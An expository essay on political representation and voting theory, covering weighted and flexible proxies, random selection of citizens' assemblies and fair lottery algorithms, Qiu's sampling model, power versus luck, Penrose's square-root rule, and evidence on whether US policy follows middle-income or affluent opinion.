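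The theorems assume that each district passes on a single vote or ranking that counts for everyone in it. Districts can avoid this defect by passing on their margins, which can be added. Suppose each district's member has as many votes as the winning margin there. In the fifteen-voter example, the two supporters have one vote each and the opponent has five, so the proposal loses by 3, as it would in a direct vote. So if every district is faithfully represented, the whole electorate is too. The drawback is that a closely divided district has almost no votes in the assembly, and an evenly divided one has none.

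Another possibility is to do without districts, as in Pivato and Soh's system of freely chosen, weighted legislators. They showed that, with a large electorate, the legislature would very probably make the same decisions as a direct vote. Soh Voutsa extended this result to approval voting and to majority judgment, in which voters grade the alternatives.

Weights that stay the same on every issue have a limit, however, which five voters and three yes-or-no issues are enough to show.

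| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | no | no |
| Voter 2 | no | yes | no |
| Voter 3 | no | no | yes |
| Voters 4 and 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose one candidate would always vote yes and the other always no. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each agree with the second candidate on two of the three issues, so that candidate wins by three votes to two and then votes against the majority on every issue. *Flexible representative democracy* gives a version with eleven voters and eleven issues, based on an example by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. If both candidates sat on the council with weights fixed at three votes to two, the outcome would be just as bad.

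Abramowitz and Mattei avoid this limit with flexible weights, which voters can move from issue to issue. With both candidates on the council, the majority could win on all three issues. More generally, the majority could win on any issue where at least one representative takes its side, a condition Abramowitz and Mattei call coverage.

Their simulations suggest that coverage is much easier to achieve than agreement. They generated 501 voters and 60 candidates, decided everyone's opinion on each issue by a coin toss, and had the voters elect 21 representatives under several rules. With few issues, the best rules produced assemblies that agreed with the majority of voters nearly 80% of the time. With many issues, the figure fell to around 60%, compared with 50% for a randomly chosen assembly. Every issue was covered in every run, as expected with coin tosses, because the chance that all 21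 representatives oppose the majority on a given issue is about one in two million. Real opinions on different issues are correlated, which should make elections better at matching the majority but could also produce an assembly that unanimously holds a position most voters reject. Weights fixed for a whole term brought no noticeable improvement. This seems at odds with Pivato and Soh's result, but the two models make different assumptions about how opinions are distributed.

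Flexible weights can also make decisions worse if only some people use them. Suppose 60 of 100 villagers support a proposal, as do three of the five councillors. If nobody moves a vote, each councillor has 20 votes and the proposal passes by 60 to 40. If all 40 opponents move their votes to the two councillors who agree with them and the supporters do nothing, those two councillors also keep 24 of the supporters' votes, and the proposal fails by 64 to 36. The system favours whichever side is more attentive, as referendums with low turnout do. Supporters who did nothing would be sure to win only if all five councillors agreed with them.

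### Whether a copy has anything to debate

If the best assembly is the one that votes as the electorate would, it has no reason to deliberate. Suppose that, in the council that faithfully represents the hundred villagers, the member who ranks the plans B, C, A learns in debate that B's site floods, and moves B to last place. The council now prefers C to each of the other plans by 40 votes to 20. It has learned something useful and escaped the cycle, but it is no longer faithful, because the villagers, who missed the debate, still prefer B to C by 60 to 40.

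Arguably, the council should be compared with what the villagers would decide if they had heard the same arguments. Chamberlin and Courant required something similar, that a member respond to arguments as the voter would. But even a council whose members all do so can stop being faithful, because villagers whose preferences cancelled out before the debate may not cancel out afterwards. If all forty villagers who ranked the plans B, C, A heard about the flooding and changed their minds as their member did, the village would prefer C to B by 80 to 20, a margin three times the council's. The council missed half the change because twenty of those forty had no votes there.

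In the bypass example, the effect can reverse a decision. The single councillor representing a town split 60 to 40 in favour may be a supporter whom no argument would persuade. If a good argument would change the minds of fifteen of the sixty, the informed town would reject the bypass by 55 to 45, but the councillor would still approve it. She would also have nobody to debate with. An assembly meant to respond to reasons needs members who represent the people whose votes cancel out, and Chamberlin and Courant's rule is designed to provide them.

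An assembly could instead debate and leave the final decision to a wider vote. Abramowitz and Mattei keep a fixed group of elected representatives partly because somebody has to draft legislation, which is hard when anyone can be anyone's proxy. In *Flexible representative democracy*, the representatives can vote publicly first, which gives citizens time to hear the arguments and move their voting weight before the count. The economist Martin Shubik had earlier proposed holding every referendum twice to allow time for debate.

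Such an assembly still has much power because it decides which plans people vote on and in what order. When majorities form a cycle, as the hundred villagers' do, this control is enough to determine the result.

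## Random samples as representatives

Putting together Feld and Grofman's faithful assembly requires already knowing the electorate's margin on every pair of plans. Drawing members by lot, an idea that goes back to ancient Athens, doesn't require this knowledge. If officials pick a hundred residents of a town at random, the hundred will probably split on the bypass much as the town does, and also on questions that nobody has thought of yet. On this account, they represent the town because of how they were chosen, even though nobody voted for them.

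### What a random draw guarantees

Suppose 60% of a large town supports the bypass and 40% opposes it. Officials draw five residents and let the majority decide. The chance that opponents hold at least three of the five seats is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

so the panel reverses the town's view about 32% of the time. Larger panels do much better, and they are also less likely to miss a small group altogether.

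| Members drawn | Chance that the 40% hold most of the seats | Chance that a 4% minority has no member |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 82% |
| 25 | 15% | 36% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

If the town splits 52 to 48, even a random panel of 100 people votes against the majority about 31% of the time. A mistake matters less when the split is this close, because it disappoints 52% of people, while a referendum would disappoint 48%. *Representative Committees of Peers* (Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2020) accounts for this by counting how often people end up on the losing side over many yes-or-no issues, and compares a random panel with a referendum on every issue. In this town, a panel of 100 produces only about 3% more disappointment than a referendum. At worst, a panel of three produces 32% more, when the minority is about 23% of the population.

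For a panel of *k* members, the worst-case excess shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*, whatever people's opinions and however large the town, so a panel four times as big has about half the excess. If each member's time has a fixed cost, the best panel size grows as the two-thirds power of the population, so a town eight times as large should have a panel four times as large. Meir and colleagues also prove that, when there are many issues, no rule in a broad family, including the flexible weights of Abramowitz and Mattei, has a better worst case. They say they do not aim to represent minorities, since the panel is only a step towards a decision that applies to everybody.

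These guarantees apply to the method of drawing, so any particular panel may still be a bad one. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces how statisticians came to accept this. In the 1890s the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer promised an "approximate miniature" of the population. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample, so a representative method could still produce a lopsided sample. The statistician Frederick Stephan remarked in 1939 that this is little comfort to "the victim of a poor draw". A polling company can draw a new sample next month, but a new panel would come too late for a town that has already built a bypass on the advice of a lopsided one.

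### Sampling people and issues together

A town can't ask everyone about every issue it has to settle. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, models a population by a list of pairs, each made up of a randomly drawn issue and one random person's view of it. More important issues are drawn more often. A mechanism must use this list to pick a programme, meaning a decision on every issue. Some programmes may be off limits, perhaps because the budget can't cover both a library and a swimming pool. Qiu had in mind juries, legislatures, company boards, and AI models trained on samples of human judgements.

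When every issue is a yes-or-no question, Qiu's version of majority voting selects the permitted programme that agrees with the most answers in the sample. A programme's true score is the chance that a random person agrees with it on a random issue. Qiu shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every permitted programme's score in the sample is within ε of its true score if the number of pairs is at least

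(*c*/ε²) × *d* × (log *d* + log 1/ε + log 1/δ)

Here *c* is a constant and *d*, the VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), measures how flexible the permitted programmes are. *d* is the size of the largest set of issues on which the permitted programmes include every combination of yes and no. If a council can decide ten issues separately, *d* is 10. If it must adopt one of two party manifestos that disagree about everything, *d* is 1, because on any two issues the manifestos offer only two of the four combinations.

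The more programmes a council can choose from, the more likely it is that one of them fits the sample by luck. Suppose the town is evenly split on each of 1,000 issues, and the sample contains one person's answer on each. A council free to decide each issue separately will find a programme that agrees with 100% of the sample, but that programme, like every other, agrees with only 50% of the town's answers. If the council could only say yes to everything or no to everything, the better of its two programmes would agree with slightly more than half the sample, which is close to the true 50%.

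Once every score is accurate to within ε, the winning programme is at most 2ε worse than the best one available, because at worst the sample has overrated the winner by ε and underrated the best by ε. The formula doesn't include the size of the population. Halving the error takes a little more than four times as many answers. Qiu doesn't give a value for *c*, so the formula shows how a sample must grow but not how many people to ask.

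In this model, a sample represents a population to the extent that we can infer from it how well a programme would suit that population. Nobody in the sample acts for anyone else, argues a case or casts a vote, and different people may answer on different issues. A minority of 4% counts for 4% of the score, so the best programme may go against that minority's views on every issue even if the sample represents the population perfectly.

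Larger samples make the inference more accurate, but they don't remove the problem Arrow found. Qiu proves that when issues have three or more possible outcomes and programmes are unrestricted, no mechanism meets all of the following conditions for every population. In these conditions, "almost always" means that the chance of an exception shrinks exponentially as the sample grows.

- If everybody prefers one outcome to another, the mechanism almost always avoids the reverse order.
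- The mechanism's order of two outcomes almost always depends only on how people rank those two.
- Unless people are evenly split between two outcomes, the mechanism almost always puts them in the same order.

The proof divides the population into an odd number of equal blocs, each with a single ranking, and treats each bloc as one of Arrow's voters. An odd number of blocs can't tie, so by the last condition the result converges to one fixed ranking as the sample grows. The mechanism would then be a social welfare function that meets Arrow's conditions, including having no dictator, since its result doesn't depend on who gave which answer. Arrow proved that no such function exists. In a village where three equal groups form a majority cycle, a perfect sample has the same cycle.

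Restricting the programmes can help, but Qiu proves that a single issue with three outcomes that the group can reorder freely is enough to bring the impossibility back. In one of Qiu's examples, a jury ranks acquittal, community service and prison for each of three defendants. One stole $5,000 and another $50,000, and the jury may not treat the smaller theft more harshly, which limits how it can reorder the outcomes for those two. The third defendant faces an unrelated fraud charge, and the jury may rank that defendant's outcomes in any order, so the impossibility returns.

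### Volunteers and quotas

Qiu's guarantee assumes that every answer comes from a random member of the population. That assumption fails for citizens' assemblies, in which people drawn by lot study a question and make recommendations, because most people who are invited decline. Organisers typically write to thousands of residents, and Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, put the usual response rate at 2% to 5%. Graduates and some other groups tend to be overrepresented among those who accept. The organisers draw the panel from these volunteers, subject to quotas for such things as age, sex and education.

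Suppose half of a town's residents are graduates, and graduates are four times as likely as others to accept an invitation to join a panel of twenty.

| | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Volunteers | 80 | 20 |
| Average seats without quotas | 16 | 4 |
| Seats with quotas | 10 | 10 |
| A volunteer's chance of a seat, with quotas | 12.5% | 50% |
| Chance of a seat for each person who got a letter, with quotas | 0.5% | 0.5% |

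The quotas make volunteers' chances of selection very unequal, but they give graduates and non-graduates the same chance overall. So it matters whether fairness means equal chances among volunteers or among residents. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) aimed to give residents equal chances, whereas the algorithms now in use are designed to make volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow.

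Quotas correct only the features that organisers record. The 1% of non-graduates who volunteered may be more confident or more interested in politics than the 99% who didn't, and meeting a quota of ten non-graduates doesn't correct that difference. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician Margaret Hogg, who held that only a random sample justifies reasoning from features one has checked to features one can't check. A panel of volunteers that meets its quotas is therefore a weaker basis for inference than a true random sample of the same size, though nobody can say exactly how much weaker.

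### Better lotteries

With a single quota, as in the town, a fair draw is easy. Real assemblies have overlapping quotas on four to eight features, and even finding one panel that satisfies them all can be a hard computing problem. The Sortition Foundation, a British non-profit that recruits assemblies, used to add members one at a time, avoiding anyone who seemed likely to make a quota impossible to meet later. Flanigan and colleagues tested this method on data from ten assemblies and found that in nine of them, some volunteers had almost no chance of a seat.

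These were mostly people with several overrepresented features. The average volunteer's chance of selection was typically more than a hundred times theirs. People like them volunteer more often, but that could justify the gap only if they accepted invitations a hundred times as often as the average person, which is impossible when the average acceptance rate is 2% or more.

Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance of being selected as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. It starts with a few valid panels, finds the fairest lottery among them, and keeps adding panels that would make the lottery fairer until there are none left. A fairly small set of panels is always enough, because only each person's chance counts. In one assembly with 312 volunteers for 35 seats, an equal chance would have been 11.2%. The lowest chance was at most 0.32% under the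 old method and 6.7% under LEXIMIN. Across the ten assemblies, the lowest chance under LEXIMIN ranged from 26% to 65% of an equal chance, with a median of 49%. In all but one, LEXIMIN also cut the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, by 5 to 16 percentage points.

Organisers adopted it quickly. For an assembly in Michigan, they turned the result into 1,000 numbered panels, so that volunteers could look up how many they were on, and drew three digits from lottery machines to choose one. In *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, Flanigan and Volić (2026) count 1,071 assemblies drawn with the free website Panelot in 2024 and 2025.

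Even when individuals have equal chances, organisers can still control which people serve together. In the town with 80 graduate volunteers and 20 others, they could put the graduates into eight fixed blocks of ten and the others into two. They could then pair each graduate block with one of the other two, using each of those four times, and draw one of the eight resulting panels. A free draw would choose from about 300,000 trillion possible panels. Everyone would have the same chance of serving under either method, but with fixed blocks the ten people in a block would always serve together, and organisers could fill a block with allies.

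de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, point out that LEXIMIN and similar algorithms have a mild form of this fault, since they spread the chances over few panels. Their own algorithm makes every valid panel equally likely. The result is the same as drawing people at random, checking the quotas, and starting again until a draw passes, which would take far too long in practice. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. The price is some inequality between individuals. On the 47 problems where they could compare all the methods, the average Gini coefficient was 0.505 for the old method, 0.478 for theirs and 0.441 for LEXIMIN.

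They also ran a test relevant to Hogg's point, leaving out one category of quotas, such as age, and checking whether the panels met it anyway. Their algorithm's panels were more likely to do so than LEXIMIN's. For a fair share of categories, none of LEXIMIN's panels met the missing quotas. If a panel is supposed to resemble the public in ways nobody has thought to check, this seems a strong reason to accept slightly less equal chances of selection.

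Volunteers also lie and drop out. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, warn that under some algorithms a volunteer can guarantee themselves a seat by guessing which group is scarce and falsely claiming to belong to it. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, study how to pick replacements for members who leave, and *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) examines how to choose panels that will stay balanced without replacements. Permanent assemblies draw a new panel every so often, so groups can get their representation over several panels, a possibility that *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) explores. A 4% minority has a 36% chance of having no seat on a random panel of 25, but only a 1.7% chance of having none on four in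 a row.

### After the members have deliberated

Members of a citizens' assembly meet to learn about an issue, and they may change their minds. Suppose 100 randomly chosen residents of the 60 to 40 town learn that the route floods and vote against the bypass by 55 to 45. The rest of the town hasn't heard about the flooding and still wants the bypass by 60 to 40.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that a randomly selected assembly should not have the power to decide. Supporters praise such assemblies both for mirroring the people and for turning raw opinions into considered ones. But the more deliberation changes the members' opinions, the less those opinions resemble the public's. Lafont calls it "a clear case of usurpation" to present the members' final view as the people's voice.

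She also argues that supporters cannot rely on either virtue alone. If assemblies should decide because they decide well, there is no reason to require that they mirror the public. One could add foreign experts or exclude citizens with an interest in the matter, and it becomes hard to explain why uninformed people should vote in elections. If assemblies should decide because they resemble the public, the resemblance holds only for the opinions members had when they arrived, which an ordinary poll could have collected.

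James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed deliberative polling, holds that a well-run panel represents the public's considered judgements, meaning what people would think if they had the same chance to hear the arguments. This is an inference from a sample to a hypothetical population, the public after deliberation. Lafont largely accepts the inference but denies that it confers authority. There is also a statistical reason for caution. A hundred members provide a hundred separate pieces of evidence about the town before they meet, but afterwards their opinions depend on each other, and one eloquent speaker or a slanted briefing could have moved them all. Organisers could check for this by running several panels separately and comparing their conclusions.

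Another reply is that governments have to act on some opinion, and an informed one is better than a reaction to headlines. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the example of lenient sentencing that works well until one offender commits a horrible crime and politicians call for harsh penalties. He proposes that a commission, partly representative of the public, oversee sentencing, out of reach of such campaigns. Lafont answers that informing the commission and bypassing everyone else leaves the public as easy to stir up as before. She thinks most Europeans have settled on opposing the death penalty, and no campaign would easily bring it back. Her answer is convincing about the long run but less useful to a government that must decide this year.

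Even if Fishkin's inference is sound, it concerns only the majority. Forty-five members of the town's panel heard about the flooding and still wanted the bypass. A supporter of the bypass who wasn't on the panel can't know whether she would have been one of them, so she has no particular reason to treat the verdict as her own. Someone who loses a referendum has no particular reason to treat the result as her own either, but she did have a vote.

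### Members whom nobody chose

That difference underlies a separate objection, that nobody authorised the members. In Pitkin's terms, they offer resemblance without authorisation or accountability. A town can vote out a councillor who ignores it, but a panel disbands when it finishes. Lafont combines the two objections when she asks why outvoted citizens should trust a majority that is "neither like them nor accountable to them".

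Assemblies chosen by lot can get their authority in the same way as juries, whose members nobody elects either. Citizens authorise the selection procedure through their laws. If a town voted to set up a panel and abide by its verdict, the panel's authority would come from that vote, in which everyone could take part, and not from the lottery. A panel that a ministry or campaign group set up on its own would lack that authority, however carefully the organisers drew the names. A weaker defence of assemblies is that everybody had an equal chance to serve, which is not the same as an equal say. In practice, it is an equal chance of receiving an invitation that at least 95% of people decline.

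*Minipublics beyond representation*, a 2019 post on a blog about selection by lot, takes a different approach, based on the work of the political theorist Michael Saward. It treats "the panel speaks for the public" as a claim, and anyone who uses the panel's results that way has to defend it in public. This approach fits assemblies that only advise, and *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* reports that the vast majority do.

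Advice can also go to the voters. Flanigan and Volić describe small panels in Oregon that study a ballot measure and write a statement about it for the electorate. They also describe the Irish assembly that recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion. Voters approved the repeal in a 2018 referendum. They kept the authority to decide, although the result doesn't show how many of them the assembly persuaded. Lafont favours such uses. If an assembly comes round to a minority's view, the minority can reopen the argument with evidence that an informed majority might agree with it.

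The line between advising and deciding isn't always clear. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent citizens' council can set the agenda. Controlling the agenda can settle the outcome, so the members of such a council may need authorisation even if they never take a binding vote.

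## Influence, luck and being on the winning side

If a town's citizens' panel rejects the bypass, a resident who opposed it but was never invited to take part gets the outcome she wanted, although nobody on the panel had heard of her. The British political theorist Brian Barry distinguished getting what you want from bringing it about in a 1980 article that asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. Lukes and Haglund (2005) quote his definitions in *Power and Luck*. Luck is your chance of getting what you want if you make no effort, and decisiveness is how much that chance rises if you do. Success, your overall probability of getting what you want, is the sum of the two.

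The resident succeeded entirely by luck. Countries can be lucky in the same way. Lukes and Haglund point out that if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. For Barry, power depends on how much opposition someone could overcome, whether or not any appears.

### Measuring success and decisiveness

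Three villagers vote by majority on whether to build a library. You want it, and each of the other two is equally likely to vote either way.

| The other two votes | Probability | Do you get the library? | Would it fail without your vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both for | 1/4 | yes | no |
| One for, one against | 1/2 | yes | yes |
| Both against | 1/4 | no | – |

You succeed three times in four and are decisive half the time, so the remaining quarter is luck. Barry's own wording also allows a different split. If you stayed at home and a coin toss settled any tie, you would get the library half the time, so voting would raise your chance only from a half to three quarters. How much of your success counts as luck depends on what would have happened if you had done nothing.

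The American political scientist Douglas Rae proposed a measure of success in 1969. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, had measured decisiveness in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented the idea in 1965. Their measures assume that every pattern of yes and no votes is equally likely, as if everybody tossed a coin. On that assumption, success and decisiveness carry the same information. When your vote is decisive, you always get your way. When it isn't, the others have already settled the matter, and your coin agrees with them half the time. So

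success = decisiveness + ½ × (1 − decisiveness)

which gives ½ + ¼ = ¾ in the village. The game theorists Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley, who established this relation in 1979, called Rae's measure "nothing but the Banzhaf index in disguise". *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) quotes the remark and proves that the formula holds for every voting rule only if all patterns of votes are equally likely. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, therefore ask for two inputs, the voting rule and the probability of each pattern of votes.

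The choice of measure may matter even when everyone votes by coin toss. Suppose a board of five can act only unanimously. A member gets her way one time in sixteen when she votes yes and every time when she votes no. Her vote is decisive one time in sixteen in both cases, so the measure of decisiveness does not reflect the difference that would matter most to a member afraid of having a proposal forced on her.

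van den Brink and Steffen (2012), in *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction*, add a distinction for people who never get to vote. If villagers vote one after another and stop once a majority is certain, the last may get what she wanted without having cast a ballot. They would call her satisfied but not successful, since for them success means that the outcome matches your vote. When everybody votes at the same time and sincerely, there is no difference.

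### Forty-nine, forty-nine and two

Three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 of a council's 100 seats, and a proposal needs 51 votes. Any two parties can pass it, as in the earlier example with 45, 45 and 10 votes, so each party is decisive when the other two disagree. If all voting patterns are equally likely, each party is decisive half the time, and the party with two seats has as much power as either large one. Leech (2010), in *Power Indices in Large Voting Bodies*, points out that raising the threshold to 52 leaves the small party with no power, because its two votes and a large party's 49 are no longer enough to pass a proposal.

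Something similar happened in the US Senate in 2001, an example the Mathematics Democracy Institute also uses. The Senate had 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats until one Republican, Jim Jeffords, became an independent and sided with the Democrats, which gave them control of the chamber.

The equality of the three parties depends on the small party being equally willing to join either large party. Suppose instead that the small party always votes with one large party, A, while A and the other large party, B, still vote as if each were tossing a coin.

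| | Seats | Decisive if all patterns are equally likely | Decisive if the small party votes with A | Success if the small party votes with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| B | 49 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Small party | 2 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

B has nearly half the seats and can speak in every debate, but its votes never matter. The table doesn't show why the small party votes with A. If it follows A's instructions, A controls the council. If A adopts the small party's positions to keep its support, the small party's two councillors do. The percentages are the same in both cases because they measure what one party could change if everyone else's votes stayed fixed.

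### Seven issues out of ten

In a village of a hundred people, sixty always vote as one bloc and the other forty as another. The blocs happen to agree on seven of the year's ten issues and disagree on the other three.

| | Issues won | Could the bloc have changed a result by voting differently? | Could one member have? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sixty | 10 | yes, on all ten | no |
| The forty | 7 | no | no |

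The forty get what they want 70% of the time, though nothing they do affects any result. The coin-toss formula would give a 50% success rate to anyone who is never decisive, which is wrong for both blocs. The forty's rate depends on how often the sixty agree with them. If opinions drifted until the blocs agreed on only two of the ten issues, it would fall to 20%, even with the same voting rule and the same people speaking for the forty. The rate also depends on which issues are put to a vote. Adding ten routine motions that everybody supports would raise it to 85%, yet the three issues the forty lose may be the ones they care about most. They would win issues on which the sixty disagree with them only under a rule that shared out the decisions.

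No single member of the sixty could have changed a result either, although together they run the village. In *How to make a difference*, Beisbart and Bovens (2009) argue that making a difference need not mean casting a critical vote, and they prefer an interpretation based on causal connections. Each of the sixty votes helps to cause the result, even if fifty-nine would have been enough.

The forty might agree with the sixty for decades. Keith Dowding, a political scientist who developed Barry's ideas, calls people systematically lucky if the structure of society regularly gives them what they want without their having to act. Capitalists are his main example, since governments facing elections need a healthy economy and so protect business without being asked. To tell such luck from power, he asks whether people can respond when somebody challenges their interests. The forty can't, so by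 this test they are merely lucky.

Lukes and Haglund think that calling capitalists lucky hides their power. Business owners constrain governments by their ordinary decisions about where to invest, whether or not they mean to influence politics. Their gains aren't inevitable, since Scandinavian countries have distributed income and power quite differently under the same economic system. Powerful people can also shape what others want. Lukes and Haglund cite campaigners who presented the repeal of the American estate tax as help for small farmers, although farms made up a tiny part of the assets taxed. If the forty agree with the sixty because the sixty own the local newspaper, even winning on all ten issues would be poor evidence that anyone had looked after the forty's interests.

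### Penrose's square-root rule

Decisiveness became a practical matter when Penrose asked how many votes each country should have in the General Assembly of the United Nations, which many people in 1946 hoped would grow into a world government. He wanted every citizen to have the same chance of affecting its decisions. The argument applies to any union of districts whose delegates vote as their own majorities wish:

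1. In a district of *n* coin-tossing voters, your vote is decisive only if the others split evenly. Totals of coin tosses typically spread over a range whose width grows as √*n*, so the chance of an exact tie shrinks as 1/√*n*. More precisely, it is about √(2/π*n*). With 101 voters it is 8%, and with 10,001 it is 0.8%.
2. Your district's delegate is decisive in the union's council with some probability *P*.
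3. You affect the union's decision only if both things happen, so your chance is *P* × √(2/π*n*).
4. For everybody's chance to be equal, *P* must be proportional to √*n*.

A city of a million therefore needs a delegate ten times as decisive as the delegate of a town of 10,000 if their citizens are to have equal influence. If delegates had votes in proportion to population, and were decisive in proportion to their votes, the city's delegate would be a hundred times as decisive, and a citizen of the city would have ten times the influence of a citizen of the town.

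The remaining problem is to find numbers of votes that produce the right values of *P*. Decisiveness need not be proportional to votes, as the council with 49, 49 and 2 seats shows, but it usually comes close to being so when there are many delegates and none dominates. One can then give each delegate votes in proportion to the square root of the district's population. Machover (2007), in *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*, reports that for the 27 member states the European Union then had, votes and decisiveness match most closely if a proposal needs 61.57% of the votes. Any threshold from about 55% to 69% works nearly as well.

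Machover, an advocate of the rule, admits that politicians have shown little enthusiasm for it. Sweden proposed something similar before the EU's summit at Nice in 2000, mainly as a convenient way to give small states more than their proportional share. Poland was almost alone in arguing for the rule itself in 2007.

### Weighting by what is at stake

Equal influence is only one possible aim. In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) look for the voting weights that give citizens the most of what they want in total. The best weight for each country is its expected surplus, the average number by which citizens who agree with their delegate outnumber those who don't.

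Three countries have one, one and three citizens, and each citizen is equally likely to want either of two options. A citizen gains 1 if the chosen option is the one she wants and loses 1 if it isn't. A country's surplus is its citizens' total gain when its majority gets its way. In a one-person country it is always 1. In the three-person country it is 3 when everyone agrees, which happens a quarter of the time, and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. If each country's weight is its average surplus, any two countries outvote the third, so the rule amounts to one vote each.

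| Rule | Expected gain, country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in proportion to population (1, 1, 3) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One vote each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 |

Proportional votes let the large country decide everything, often with two of its citizens overruling the other three people in the union. But the best rule can also leave small countries powerless. If the large country has seven citizens, its average surplus is about 2.19, more than that of the other two countries combined, so under the best rule it should decide alone. Citizens of the small countries would then get what they want half the time, by luck alone. Barberà and Jackson aim for the greatest total, and they acknowledge that this can treat citizens of different countries very unequally.

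Barberà and Jackson's weights also depend on how well a delegate represents the country. A large country whose delegate is a dictator who ignores the population should get less weight than a smaller one whose delegate follows public opinion, because the dictator's vote carries little information about what people want. Countries that care more intensely about the issues get more weight, although Barberà and Jackson leave intensity out when they calculate weights for the EU.

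For that calculation they assume that each country consists of independent blocks of people who think alike, such as farmers or union members. If blocks are the same size everywhere, larger countries have more of them, and the best weights are close to Penrose's square roots. With blocks of a million people, Germany has 83 blocks and a weight of 7.3, while France has 59 blocks and a weight of 6.2. If every country has the same number of blocks, larger countries have bigger blocks, and the best weights are proportional to population. The weights the EU adopted at Nice fit the square-root pattern much better than the proportional one, whereas the draft constitution of 2003 proposed proportional weights. Which weights were better depends on how opinion divides within countries.

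### Voters who do not toss coins

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss assumption against election results. If voters tossed coins, the winning margin would average about 0.08% (800 votes) among a million voters and 0.8% among 10,000, so large electorates should have far closer elections than small ones. In US presidential elections by state from 1960 to 2000, the percentage margin shrank only as *n* to the power 0.16, where *n* is the number of voters, rather than the 0.5 that coin-tossing predicts. The margin also depended only weakly on size in elections to Congress, American state legislatures and European national parliaments.

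The reason is that voters in a large state react to the same recession or scandal. To check this, Gelman and colleagues removed the national swing from the presidential results and shuffled congressional districts at random into imaginary states. The margins then shrank as *n* to the power 0.494, almost exactly the power of 0.5 expected if each vote were a coin toss.

Gelman and colleagues estimate that the chance of casting a decisive vote in real elections falls roughly as 1/*n*⁰·⁹. If delegates' decisiveness is proportional to their votes, then under proportional weights a citizen of the city of a million has about 1.6 times the influence of a citizen of the town of 10,000, instead of the ten times calculated earlier. Under square-root weights she has about a sixth as much. They conclude that proportional weights are basically fair.

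*The voting power approach* (2003) defends the older measures as measures of power *a priori*, which depends on the voting rule and not on anyone's present opinions. Measuring this kind of power is sensible for a constitution, since nobody knows how people will vote in fifty years. But the square-root rule relies on treating votes as independent coin tosses. This goes beyond admitting ignorance, because we can be fairly sure that a country's people will lean together, even if we don't know in which direction.

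### Whether policy follows the public

Political scientists face Barry's problem when they ask whether governments do what the public wants. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) covers 1,779 policy changes that pollsters asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each one, Gilens and Page estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people richer than 90% of the population, recorded where major interest groups stood, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

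Their statistical model estimates how much a policy's chance of adoption rises as support for it goes from its lowest level to its highest. With each group considered separately, the figure was 0.64 for middle-income citizens, 0.81 for the affluent and 0.59 for interest groups. With all three in the model together, it was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups, but only 0.03 for middle-income citizens. Policy seemed to follow middle-income opinion only because that opinion resembled that of the affluent.

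Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the data in 2017 and found that majorities of the middle and the rich took the same side on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, a gap that could easily be chance with so few cases. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the model tends to underestimate middle-income influence by a wide margin. The two groups' opinions are so closely related that their effects are hard to separate statistically. The three measures together explained only about 7% of the variation in what the government did. Peter Enns added that the middle and the rich tend to favour the same proposals most strongly, so a government that listened only to the rich would still give the middle much of what it wants.

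Gilens and Page had already accepted that ordinary citizens often get the policies they favour, and called this "democracy by coincidence". In his reply to Enns, Gilens argued that coincidence is not enough. Agreement on 90% of proposals can't refute them, because the forty in the village won seven issues out of ten with no influence. The 53% figure for disputed cases is a better objection. If the rich controlled policy as the sixty control the village, they would have won nearly all of those cases. But an even split doesn't prove that the two groups have equal influence, because it could also arise if neither had any.

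Counting majorities also loses information, because a proposal with 51% support in one group and 49% in the other counts as a disagreement, while one with 51% and 90% doesn't. In his 2012 book *Affluence and Influence*, Gilens looked instead at proposals on which support differed by at least ten percentage points, and found that policy followed the affluent and hardly responded to the middle. On the American evidence, the affluent probably have more influence than the middle, but the estimate that the middle has almost none is much less secure.

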